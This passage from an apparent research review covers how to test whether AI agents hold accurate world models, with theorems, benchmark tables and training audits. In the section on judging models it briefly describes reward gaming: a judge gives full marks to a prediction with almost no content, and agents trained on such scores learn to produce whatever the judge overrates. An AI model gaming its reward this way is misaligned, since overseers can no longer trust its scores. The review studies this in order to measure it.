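| 5 | 3% | 97% | Right | Left |
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Right | Left |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Right | Left |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Left | Left |

The first robot switches at k = 8, so the estimate is 8/10 = 0.8. The second switches at k = 5, which gives an estimate of 0.5. But at k = 5, the second robot chooses an option with a 3% chance of success over one with a 97% chance, so its failure rate for that goal is about 0.97. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 could not make this choice.

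The error bound comes from the choices on either side of the switching point. Let X be the number of openings in N pushes, and let k* be the smallest k at which the robot turns left. Because it turned left at k* and right at k* − 1, the chance that X is at most k* and the chance that X is at least k* must both be no less than (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or about 0.47 for δ = 0.1. A standard inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, states that a random quantity lands t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. It follows that k* is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean of X, which is NP. The standard deviation of X is √(NP(1 − P)), so dividing by N gives

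|k*/N − P| ≤ √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))).

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the closed door and one for the result, and the first turn adds one more. The depth is therefore n = 2N + 1, and substituting this into the expression gives the theorem's bound. Ten pushes give a depth of 21 and a maximum error of 0.13. The earlier example of n = 51 corresponds to 25 pushes.

The tester needs to see only the robot's first turn for each goal, so the robot never has to push the door. A binary search over k reduces the number of questions to about four for ten pushes. Recovering a complete world model this way is still impractical in a large environment. Forty doors that can each be open or closed have 2⁴⁰ combinations, more than a trillion, before counting the robot's position, so a tester would have to select the transitions that matter.

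The algorithm printed in the appendix differs slightly from the proof. The proof starts from k = 0 and uses k*/N for the general bound, while the algorithm starts from k = 1 and uses (k* − ½)/N. For the door, the algorithm estimates 0.75 instead of 0.8, which is still within the bound. But a tester should follow the proof, because if a push never opened the door, the algorithm would estimate a probability of 0.05, even though the theorem's error bound is 0 when the true probability is 0.

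### Agents that fail completely at some goals

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, using ten agents for each amount.

In the simpler version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. A door that opens 80% of the time has a 10.7% chance of opening on ten pushes in a row, a 20% chance of staying shut on one push, and a 4% chance of staying shut on two in a row. A good agent therefore prefers one failure to ten openings, but ten openings to two failures. The tester places the switching point halfway, at 1.5 failures, and solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)¹·⁵, where P is the chance that the door opens. This gives an estimate of about 0.79.

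The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error up to a depth of about 50 or 100 and made almost no difference after that. The remaining error probably comes from the agents rather than the procedure. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the bottom right of the table.

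All of these agents broke the theorem's competence assumption. At every depth and amount of training, they failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem's bound was infinite. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low enough. As the agents became able to handle deeper goals with an average failure rate of 0.04, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same scaling as in the theorem's bound.

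However, every agent in the experiment had an explicit world model, learned by recording what followed each action. Each agent chose between the two runs by using its model to calculate which was more likely. The results show that the procedure can recover such a model without looking inside the agent, but not how well it would work on a model-free agent, such as the Sokoban network, which might not choose this way.

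### Immediate goals and rare outcomes

The procedure depends on goals with several steps. Suppose a robot only has to make the door open with its next action, and it can push or kick. It needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely. It will push if the chances of success are 0.8 for pushing and 0.1 for kicking, and also if they are 0.3 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal at all one-step goals, its choices place no limit on any single transition probability. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are. Goals with more steps are more informative because they can make the agent choose between different numbers of successes and failures of the same action.

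Rare outcomes are hard to estimate even with deeper goals. Suppose one push in 1,000 sets off the building's sprinklers. For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the theorem limits the error to about 0.0067, almost seven times the true probability of 0.001. The sprinklers have a 97.5% chance of staying off through 25 pushes, so a competent robot will always bet that they stay off. A robot that believed they could never go off would make the same choices. To guarantee an error of at most half the true probability, the tester would need 4,440 pushes, or goals of depth 8,881.

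An agent can have a very low failure rate and still badly underestimate the risk of a rare disaster. A one-in-a-thousand event hardly changes how often the agent achieves its goals, and the failure rate doesn't account for how much damage the event would do.

Even an exact transition function leaves out some causal knowledge. Suppose a successful push both unlocks the door and turns on a light above it. A robot can predict both changes perfectly without knowing whether the lock triggers the light or the light triggers the lock. It would need to know this to predict what a push does after someone cuts the wire between them. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model, so handling new environments takes more knowledge than handling new goals in the same environment.

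### Whether the agent uses the model

Suppose a robot is controlled by a table that lists the correct first turn for each value of k. The tester could find the switching point and calculate the probability of 0.8 from it, even though the table contains no predictions of what a push will do. The theorem also applies to this robot, as long as its table covers enough goals and its choices are good enough.

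Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that it doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. Yet they conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. That conclusion is justified if "world model" means information that someone could extract from the agent's behaviour, but less secure if it means something in the agent that makes predictions. A table covering every goal and history in a complex environment would be impossibly large, so a real network would have to compress it, and computing with a world model is one plausible way to do so. But the theorem doesn't prove that networks do this. Evidence about whether an agent uses a world model has to come from elsewhere, such as the interventions on the Sokoban network.

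The theorem also assumes what an accuracy test is supposed to establish. Its bound holds only if the agent is competent, and a competent agent can't be far wrong about the transitions in question. To check that the agent is competent, a tester would have to know the best possible chance of success for each goal, which depends on the true transition function.

Richens and colleagues offer an alternative that suits an accuracy test better, in which the tester assumes that the agent does well according to its own world model rather than in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, with the same bound. In the door example, the tester would conclude from the switch at k = 5 that the robot acts on a probability of 0.5, and could compare this with the real door's 0.8.

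This version still works only if the robot's choices follow from some model. A robot with a habit of turning left would switch too early, whatever it expected the door to do. The tester could detect the habit by swapping the two turns, so that turning right goes with "at most k". If the switching point moved, the original estimate would reflect the habit as well as any prediction. An agent may also plan badly with an accurate model, which would make the model look less accurate than it is.

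### Randomised choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. If a robot turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, the tester treats left as its preference and looks for the value of k at which the preference changes. The failure rate must now be below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a coin for every turn would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate on each of these goals, and its choices would contain no information about the door.

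The new bound is looser. For N pushes, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 pushes, this comes to about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't see the full state of its environment, a case the original theorem left open. The result covers even a world in which every state looks the same, because the goals have no deadline. Since an agent that acts at random will eventually push the closed door the required number of times, even if it can't tell when it has done so, only its first choice requires any knowledge.

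The result therefore relies on goals about the true state of the world, which the agent may achieve without knowing that it has. If the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could do perfectly well without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, since acting at random would no longer be the best policy.

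The third extension simplifies the goals. In the original procedure, a goal about 25 pushes has to list every possible order of openings and failures, which makes more than 33 million (2²⁵) lists. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two lists are enough, such as a run of openings or a run of failures. The 2025 experiments used the same kind of choice. As the runs get longer, the error shrinks in proportion to log N/N, faster than the 1/√N of the original bound.

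The faster rate helps only with very long runs. For an optimal agent and P = 0.5, the new error bound becomes smaller than the original only when N reaches about 700. At N = 25, the new bound, 2 ln(N + 1)/N, is 0.26, while the original is 0.10. The main benefit of the extension is that it requires the agent to be good at far fewer and simpler goals.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent isn't optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. For example, suppose an agent does 1% worse than the best policy at each sub-goal after the first. At depth 101, its success rate is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the best possible, so its failure rate is at least 0.63. For P = 0.5, the original theorem's error limit for this agent never falls below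 about 0.12, because at greater depths the rising failure rate outweighs the benefit of more pushes.

Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour counts as competent. The robot that switched at k = 5 would be choosing perfectly in a building whose door opened half the time. A tester can't tell from the robot's choices alone which building it is in, and so needs outside evidence about the door.

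Their method therefore tests one transition at a time against a known probability, which could come from a simulator, recorded transitions or a separate experiment. The robot chooses between having the door open exactly r times in ten pushes and exactly r + 1 times. If it acts on the true probability of 0.8, it prefers the larger number up to r = 7 and the smaller one from r = 8. For a robot with a failure rate of 0.1, these choices imply a probability between 0.706 and 0.833, which includes the true value, so the transition passes. A robot that acted on 0.5 would switch to the smaller number at r = 5. This implies a probability of at most 0.571, so the transition would fail.

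For a transition that passes, the estimate is (r* + ½)/(N + 1), where r* is the switching point. In this example it is 8.5/11, or about 0.77. If δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 pushes, this is about 0.055, roughly half the original bound of 0.105. But the second term, here 0.031, doesn't shrink with more pushes, because a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose either option when the two are almost equally likely, however many pushes the goal involves. For these values of P and δ, the original bound becomes tighter beyond about 240 pushes, provided the robot can keep its failure rate that low.

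Lu and colleagues report a larger advantage at n = 100, with a limit of 0.67% for their method and 5.31% for the original one. These limits may not be directly comparable, because n counts pushes in their algorithm but sub-goals in the original theorem. With 100 pushes for both, the original method's limit would be about 3.7%.

They tested the method on agents that had learned an explicit world model from 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered probabilities were much more accurate for transitions that passed than for those that didn't, and the gap grew as the goals got deeper. Some gap was inevitable because a transition passes only if the agent's choices are consistent with its true probability.

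A second experiment tested whether the certificates could predict an agent's success. In a maze with 625 cells, the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent consistently found a nearly optimal route to the key and then the door. When it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The certificates were a useful guide in this maze, but Lu and colleagues point out that a failed certificate may reflect a planning mistake rather than a wrong world model.

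## AutumnBench: questioning an agent after free exploration

Recovering an agent's transition probabilities from its choices works only if the agent is already competent in its environment. A tester can also put the agent in an environment it has never seen and check how well it learns the rules by exploring. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for this called WorldTest. The agent first explores without any goal or reward, then does a scored task in an altered version of the same environment. The paper's benchmark, AutumnBench, applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, for a total of 129 tasks.

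### Why reward in the original environment isn't enough

Many benchmarks score an agent by the reward it collects in the environment where it learned. Suppose a robot earns a point for reaching a storeroom, in a building where every door works the same way each time. After enough attempts, it could memorise "left, push, forward, forward, right" and earn the point on every trip. A second robot that had learned how all the doors work would earn the same score. Their scores would differ only if the tester locked a door on the route or named a different room, because only the second robot could work out a new route.

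A later version of the paper, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, uses the term *environment-level queries* for questions that separate these two robots. Their answers depend on the whole environment, not just on the sequences of events someone has observed. Examples include whether any series of actions leads to the roof and what would happen if someone reversed a lock. Two world models can make the same predictions about everything that happens under one policy and still differ on both questions. The detour test on the Manhattan taxi networks similarly forced the networks off the routes they would otherwise have taken.

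### How WorldTest works

The protocol has four stages:

1. The tester tells the agent what type of task will follow, such as spotting a changed rule, but not the details, such as which rule will change or when.
2. The agent explores for as long as it likes. Because there is no reward, it has to decide for itself what is worth finding out. It can also reset the environment to its starting state, which lets it repeat an experiment with one difference.
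3. When the agent is ready, the tester creates the scored task. In the paper's notation, τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H), where M is the original environment and ξ stands for the details of the task. M′ is the altered environment, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps. The alteration and the new goal make it harder to succeed by repeating a memorised sequence.
4. The tester scores only what the agent does. The same test therefore works for people, neural networks and hand-written programs, whatever form their world models take.

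AutumnBench tells the agent the type of task in advance, so the agent can explore with that task in mind. Each of the 129 tasks also has its own exploration phase. AutumnBench therefore doesn't test whether a model learned in one exploration phase can support all three types of task.

### One world, three tasks

Most of the worlds are 16 × 16 grids of coloured cells, though the smallest is 3 × 3 and the largest 25 × 25. They include simulations of plant growth and sandcastles, simplified arcade games, and the strategy game Nim. The agent can press one of four arrow keys, click a cell or do nothing. It sees only the colours, so it has to infer any hidden variables. A little under half of the worlds are partly random.

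Warrier and colleagues illustrate their programming language with a treasure hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. The arrow keys move a grey probe. The grid contains three treasures. One is visible as a gold cell, and clicking a hidden treasure reveals it. A blue bar along the top row indicates how far the probe is from the nearest treasure. At each step, the program adds a random error of −1, 0 or 1 to the squared distance, then lights up one more cell than the result, up to a maximum of five. The bar can therefore go dark only when the probe is on a treasure.

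The following made-up examples show how each type of task would work in this world.

**Masked-frame prediction.** The agent watches a recording in which the probe moves to an apparently empty square and the bar goes dark. The probe then moves away, and the next action is a click on that square. A mask covers this part of the last frame, and the agent has to choose its contents from six options. If the agent has learned the rules, it chooses the option with a gold cell on the square. It scores 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise.

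**Change detection.** The agent plays a version of the world in which a rule changes partway through. Suppose that once the agent has revealed a treasure, the left key moves the probe right. If the agent first presses left after that at step 20, this is the first step that the old rules can't explain. The agent scores 1 for reporting step 19 or 20 and 0 for anything earlier. For a later step, the score is

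1.377 / (1 − x e^(−x)) − 1.178,

where x is the reported step divided by the correct one. Step 30 scores 0.89 and step 40 scores 0.71. An agent that hasn't learned about the random error might report a change too early, because the bar can grow or shrink even when the probe stays still.

In the **planning** task, the agent has to make part of the grid match a target, and it can no longer reset. Suppose the target is a top row with no blue cells. The agent should move the probe onto the visible treasure and then do nothing, because at each step the random error has a one-in-three chance of being −1, which makes the bar go dark. The agent scores 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't.

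### How people and models scored

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and collected 20 human attempts at each task. Some participants seemed to make little effort, so the researchers used the 80th-percentile score on each task to represent a person who takes it seriously. They compared these scores with those of five reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models date from around mid-2025, and each attempted each task once.

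People saw a coloured grid that updated three to eight times a second. The models received the grid as lists of colour names and had no time limit on each step.

| Model | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
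| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 15.7% |

People scored 90.2% overall and did better than the models on all three types of task. More expensive models tended to score higher in 25 of the worlds, but in the other 18 they tended to score about the same or lower.

Some of the models' scores are close to chance. An agent that guessed would get about 17% of the masked frames right. Each Gemini model got 11 of 43 right (about 26%), and a guessing agent would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

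On the planning tasks, the researchers also tested an agent that chose its actions at random. On average, it reached the target within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time, more often than any model in the table. It probably took many more steps than the models did, so this doesn't mean it was better at planning. But it reached nine of the targets every time, so success on those tasks is weak evidence of a correct world model.

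The change-detection formula also gives late answers a score of at least about 20%, however late they are. Random actions triggered the rule change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time, so an agent could act at random for that long, report the last step and score at least 16% on average. That would beat Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen. Claude averaged 9.5%, so it must have scored zero on at least half of these tasks, perhaps because it often reported a change before there was one.

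### Resets and repeated experiments

During exploration, resetting or doing nothing made up about a quarter of the different actions people tried, but at most 11.5% of those any model tried. The models mostly pressed arrow keys and clicked cells.

People also used resets more systematically than the models did. Warrier and colleagues compared what was done just before and just after each reset by finding the longest series of actions that appeared in the same order in both. If someone does "up, up, click, left" before a reset and "up, up, click, right" after it, three of the four actions match, for a ratio of 0.75. People averaged 0.64, while the models averaged between 0.19 and 0.36. This suggests people were repeating experiments with a small change to see its effect.

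Better exploration probably explains only part of the gap in scores. People triggered 92.5% of a world's conditional rules at least once while exploring, compared with 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 69.3% for Qwen. Models tended to score higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, but the correlations were modest (0.29 to 0.40), and Claude triggered most of the rules but still scored only 25.6%. However, seeing a rule operate once may not be enough to work out what caused the change.

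### Keeping a rule after contrary evidence

One published set of notes records Claude 4 Sonnet's attempt at a masked-frame task in a world that starts with a single blue cell. The model pressed the right key, saw the cell move left and concluded that the controls were reversed. After a few more presses, it decided that the left key moved the cell right and the other three keys moved it left.

The cell was probably moving at random, whatever the model pressed. The benchmark classes this world as random, and its program is seven lines long, with one conditional rule. The model could have tested its theory by doing nothing for a few steps, but its exploration notes contain no sign that it tried this.

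In the test recording, the cell moved even when nobody pressed a key. The model wrote that this differed from what it had seen before, but it kept looking for a fixed pattern and never considered that the movement might be random. It also misread the grid, which is a separate error from mispredicting what an action does. It described a move from (7, 7) to (6, 7) as "left" during exploration and "up" during the test.

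Warrier and colleagues report that models often failed to revise their rules, especially in the masked-frame tasks. A model might note that the recording contradicted a rule and still use that rule to choose its answer. They drew this conclusion from the models' notes, so it is less certain than the measured differences in resets.

### Other explanations for the gap

The 80th percentile makes the human score look much better than an average would. If only 5 of the 20 people complete a planning task, the human score for that task is 1. The models' scores got no such boost. A model with a 25% chance of success on every task would have an expected score of 25% from single runs, but about 60% from 20 runs per task under the human scoring rule. Real models would probably gain less, because they seem to have almost no chance on some tasks. The comparison still exaggerates the difference between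 a typical person and a typical run of a model.

Single runs also make the models' scores noisy. With 43 tasks of each type, a score of 28% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The small differences between o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet on masked frames and planning could therefore easily be due to chance.

The wording of the prompt may matter too. Warrier and colleagues tried four prompts on 24 of the tasks and concluded that differences between models mattered more than differences between prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score ranged only from 0.17 to 0.19, but Claude 4 Sonnet's ranged from 0.06 to 0.26. With so few tasks, some of that variation could be due to chance.

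Even a perfect world model doesn't guarantee a high score. The researchers gave an agent the true program for every world, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three types of task. When planning, it looked at most ten actions ahead and considered at most ten possibilities at a time, although a 16 × 16 grid has 256 cells to click. To detect changes, it compared a simulation of the altered world with one of the original, but in a random world two simulations can differ even if the rules are the same.

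A model's low score could similarly come from poor planning or poor use of its memory. The models had the full history of their exploration available. Claude 4 Sonnet's history took up on average only 1.3% of the text it could handle at once, so lack of space was not its problem, but it may still have failed to use what it had seen.

*Dual Exam* (2026) describes the same difficulty when the agent and the world model are separate systems. In a pilot study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the actions and a video generator, Seedance 2.5, produced the next view. The pair completed none of 150 tasks. In one task, the agent had to pack a passport, medicine and a charger into a blue backpack. The generated video replaced the backpack with a smaller blue pouch, and the agent kept packing. The researchers couldn't tell from the final result alone how much each system had contributed to the failure, so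 they then tested agents in environments with fixed responses, and video or image generators on fixed sequences of actions.

In AutumnBench, a tester could similarly separate failures to learn a world's rules from other failures by giving the agent the true rules before the scored task. Any remaining failures would come from how the agent read the grid or applied the rules.

### Newer models and ARC-AGI-3

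Warrier and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with the same prompts and one run per task. It scored 39.9% overall, compared with 27.5% for o3. It did better than o3 on masked frames, where it scored 44.2%, and on planning, where it scored 55.8%, but its change-detection score of 19.8% was slightly lower. In 12 of the worlds, no model had yet scored above zero on any task.

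ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, also requires learning from interaction. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, the foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

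ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent's success at playing its games, not the accuracy of its world model. An agent has to learn something about the effects of its actions to win an unfamiliar game, so a high score is evidence that it can learn from interaction. But like the robot that memorised its route to the storeroom, an agent can succeed while being wrong about the effects of moves it never makes. To find those errors, a tester could ask the agent to predict the results of such moves, or change a rule after the game and see whether the agent notices.

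## Language-model agents: checking stated predictions against what happens

AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3 score what an agent does. A language model can also write down what it expects to happen, which allows a more direct test. The tester gives the model a task, the history so far, the current observation and an action, and asks it to predict the next observation. The environment then carries out the action, and the tester compares the result with the prediction. The model must make its prediction before it sees the result, because otherwise it could change the prediction to fit. The tester can also choose actions that the model would rarely take.

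Much of this research uses ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. After each action, the game returns a short description, such as a list of the objects on a countertop, or "Nothing happens" if the action fails.

### Deciding whether a written prediction is right

A correct prediction may be worded differently from the real description, so the tester needs a rule for what counts as a match. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes a prediction from a task in which the agent has to put a knife on a side table. The action is to go to countertop 1, and the model predicts that the agent will be there and see a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop holds forks, a spoon, wine bottles and two butter knives, among other things, but nothing that the game calls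 a knife.

*Exact match* would mark this prediction wrong, but it would also fail a prediction that listed the right objects in different words. It suits outcomes with only one correct form, such as the number returned by a command that counts the bytes in a file.

*Embedding similarity* compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way. In ALFWorld, Yu's group counts a prediction as correct if the score is above 0.8. They don't give the score for the knife example, but it could well be above 0.8, because both texts describe a countertop with cutlery and bottles on it. The measure can miss small differences that matter. In τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service,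 a missing field in a database reply may barely change the similarity, so the researchers scored those replies by word overlap.

A *judging model* is another language model that reads the prediction and the real result and decides whether they agree. Its verdict depends on its instructions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) told their judge to check the effect of the action and ignore details the predicting model couldn't have known, such as which objects are on a countertop the agent has just reached. The knife prediction is right by that rule, because the agent does arrive at the countertop. Yu's group also hired human annotators and told them to reject any prediction that could mislead the agent's next decision. They would have to reject the knife prediction, because the agent would expect to find the knife it needs.

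A judging model may also accept a prediction with almost no content. In another ALFWorld task, a model predicted only that the next observation would describe what was on countertop 1 or anything special about it. The judge, a much larger model, gave this full marks. This weakness matters most when the judge's scores are used as training rewards, because the model learns to repeat whatever the judge overrates. Yu and colleagues found that agents trained this way completed 14.5% of ALFWorld tasks when the judge could score predictions only 0 or 1, and 3.6% when it could give partial credit. The untrained agent completed 13.0%, and one trained with embedding similarity as the reward completed 32.6%.

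The scoring rule can also change how much a model seems to have learned. Yu's and Che's groups used nearly the same method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model with seven billion parameters, to predict true outcomes in ALFWorld. The table shows the share of predictions that were correct under each rule.

| Scoring rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (Yu and colleagues) | 16.8% | 76.2% |
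| Human annotators (Yu and colleagues) | 11.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging model (Che and colleagues) | 45.8% | 57.0% |

The groups used different training data and test transitions, which may explain part of the difference. But Che's judge ignores most details about objects, and those details may be much of what the model learned.

None of these rules tests calibration, because the model writes a single outcome instead of giving probabilities. In τ²-Bench, the next observation is often a customer's reply. One model listed several likely replies in its reasoning, but only the one it settled on counted towards its score.

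### Training on true, mismatched and random outcomes

Several recent methods train agents to predict the results of their actions, in the hope that better predictions will lead to better choices. Agents trained this way often complete more tasks. A September 2026 audit by Che and colleagues tested whether the predictions are the reason.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 recorded transitions from ALFWorld and, in separate runs, on 20,000 from ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. For each transition, the model wrote eight predictions. The training method, called GRPO, makes predictions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The runs differed only in how the researchers set the rewards:

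- **True outcomes.** A prediction earned 1 if its similarity to the real next observation was above 0.8, and 0 otherwise.
- **Mismatched outcomes.** The rule was the same, but the target was a real observation from a different transition. After the agent opened a microwave, for example, the target might be the view of a shelf.
- **Coin flips.** Each prediction earned 0 or 1 at random, whatever it contained.

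A judging model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then scored predictions for 1,200 held-out transitions from each game. To measure task success, the researchers had each model attempt every task 64 times. One version of ALFWorld listed the available actions in the prompt at each step, while the other required the model, which knew the general format of actions, to compose each one itself.

| Training in ALFWorld | Correct predictions | Listed actions: success per attempt | Listed actions: solved within 64 attempts | Unlisted actions: success per attempt | Unlisted actions: solved within 64 attempts |
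|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

When actions were listed, the model trained on mismatched outcomes was almost 30 percentage points less accurate than the one trained on true outcomes, but its success rate was less than 3 points lower. Using coin flips raised single-attempt success by nearly three-quarters as much as using true outcomes, and led to the most tasks solved within 64 attempts.

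When the prompt didn't list the actions, the model trained on true outcomes made the best predictions but had the lowest success of the three trained models. It failed to carry out an action on 65% of its steps, compared with 50% for the model trained on mismatched outcomes.

In ScienceWorld, training on true outcomes raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, while training on mismatched outcomes lowered it to 10.1%. But the model trained on true outcomes succeeded on only 1.7% of single attempts, compared with 1.1% for the model trained on mismatched outcomes. Within 64 attempts, they solved 11.5% and 14.5% of the tasks, respectively, while the model trained on coin flips solved 16%.

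Che and colleagues also tried a second training method in ALFWorld. They gave a fixed copy of the model the next observation, either true or mismatched, and trained the model to match the copy's word probabilities. Training on true outcomes again gave better predictions (59.1% against 43.8%) and a slightly higher success rate per attempt when actions were listed (29.3% against 26.7%). Without the list, the success rates per attempt were almost equal and the model trained on true outcomes solved more tasks within 64 attempts, so the reversal seen with the first method did not recur.

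All the trained models changed in similar ways. With listed actions, the untrained model spent 25% of its steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions, compared with 2% to 3% for the three models trained with GRPO. The share of steps on which the model failed to carry out an action also fell, from 63% to between 14% and 20%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from producing usable actions and avoiding repeated cycles, which doesn't require better predictions.

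The researchers also compared the models at 710 fixed points in ALFWorld games. The model trained on true outcomes favoured the real next observation over a mismatched one much more strongly than the model trained on mismatched outcomes did. The average gap was 9.19 in natural-log units, which multiplies the odds by nearly 10,000. But after reasoning in writing, these two models and the one trained on coin flips tended to choose similar actions.

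### How far the audit's conclusion extends

The audit shows that a rise in task success after prediction training isn't good evidence that better predictions caused the rise. Researchers need a control that receives the same training but with false or random targets. MuZero had a related problem, objective mismatch, in which a more accurate model didn't always lead to better play.

These results don't show that accurate predictions are useless to an agent. By the judge's count, the ALFWorld model trained on true outcomes was only about 4 points more accurate than the one trained on coin flips, so comparing the two is weak evidence about the value of accuracy. The accuracy gap was much larger in ScienceWorld, but the models failed at least 98% of their attempts there, and an agent that can rarely compose a valid action has little opportunity to benefit from knowing what the action would do.

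Another of Che's controls shows how much the results can depend on details of training. The researchers shuffled the rewards for true outcomes among the eight predictions for each transition. Like coin flips, shuffled rewards contain no information about which of the eight predictions is best. But with listed actions, the model trained on shuffled rewards solved 71.5% of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 87.2% for the model trained on coin-flip rewards.

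One possible reason is that GRPO learns only from differences between the eight rewards. If all eight are equal, shuffling them changes nothing and the model gets no reward signal from that transition. Eight coin flips all match less than 1% of the time, so coin-flip rewards almost always update the model. Chance differences between training runs could also contribute, and the study's confidence intervals cover variation between tasks, not between runs. Because two kinds of uninformative reward produced results almost 16 points apart, the reversal with unlisted actions, where mismatched outcomes led by 18 points, may have little to do with the content of the targets.

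The judging model is another source of uncertainty. When the researchers checked 60 cases that the same model had labelled as an agent revising its choice of action, they confirmed only 40. That was a different labelling task, so its error rate may not apply to the prediction scores, but the result is a reason to check those scores by hand.

The prediction comparisons all use one small model. A random reward also helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that reads screenshots, which solved 80 of 201 web-browsing tasks within 64 attempts, up from 70. But that experiment didn't include training on true or mismatched outcomes, so it doesn't test whether accurate predictions would have helped more.

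### Evidence that prediction training helps

Yu and colleagues developed Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML), the method that Che's group audited, and reached a different conclusion about why it works. In their experiments, RWML raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. On τ²-Bench, it raised the success rate of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, from 31.9% to 38.8%. Agents trained first with RWML and then with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, reached 87.9% in ALFWorld, compared with 81.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

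Yu's group ran a control that rewarded the model for correctly formatted output, whatever it predicted. That model reached only 15.1% in ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-Bench, so they attribute the gains to learning about the environment.

This seems to contradict the coin-flip result, but the two controls may differ in how much they change the model. Once a model reliably writes in the correct format, all eight of its predictions earn the same reward, so they give GRPO no further training signal. The format control may therefore have stopped changing the model early, even though it ran for as long as RWML. Coin flips keep changing the model until training ends. If this explanation is right, the format control shows that RWML's gains don't come merely from seeing more of the environment or learning the format, but they could still come from the effects of continued training that Che's group found.

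A good way to settle the disagreement would be to repeat Che's controls with Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench. Yu's group found that the weaker Qwen2.5-7B had trouble turning what it learned into better decisions on that benchmark, while stronger models gained substantially. Accurate predictions may help only once a model can act competently. Che's group cites a controlled study using Rubik's cubes, in which models that encoded the cube's state more accurately gained more from later training.

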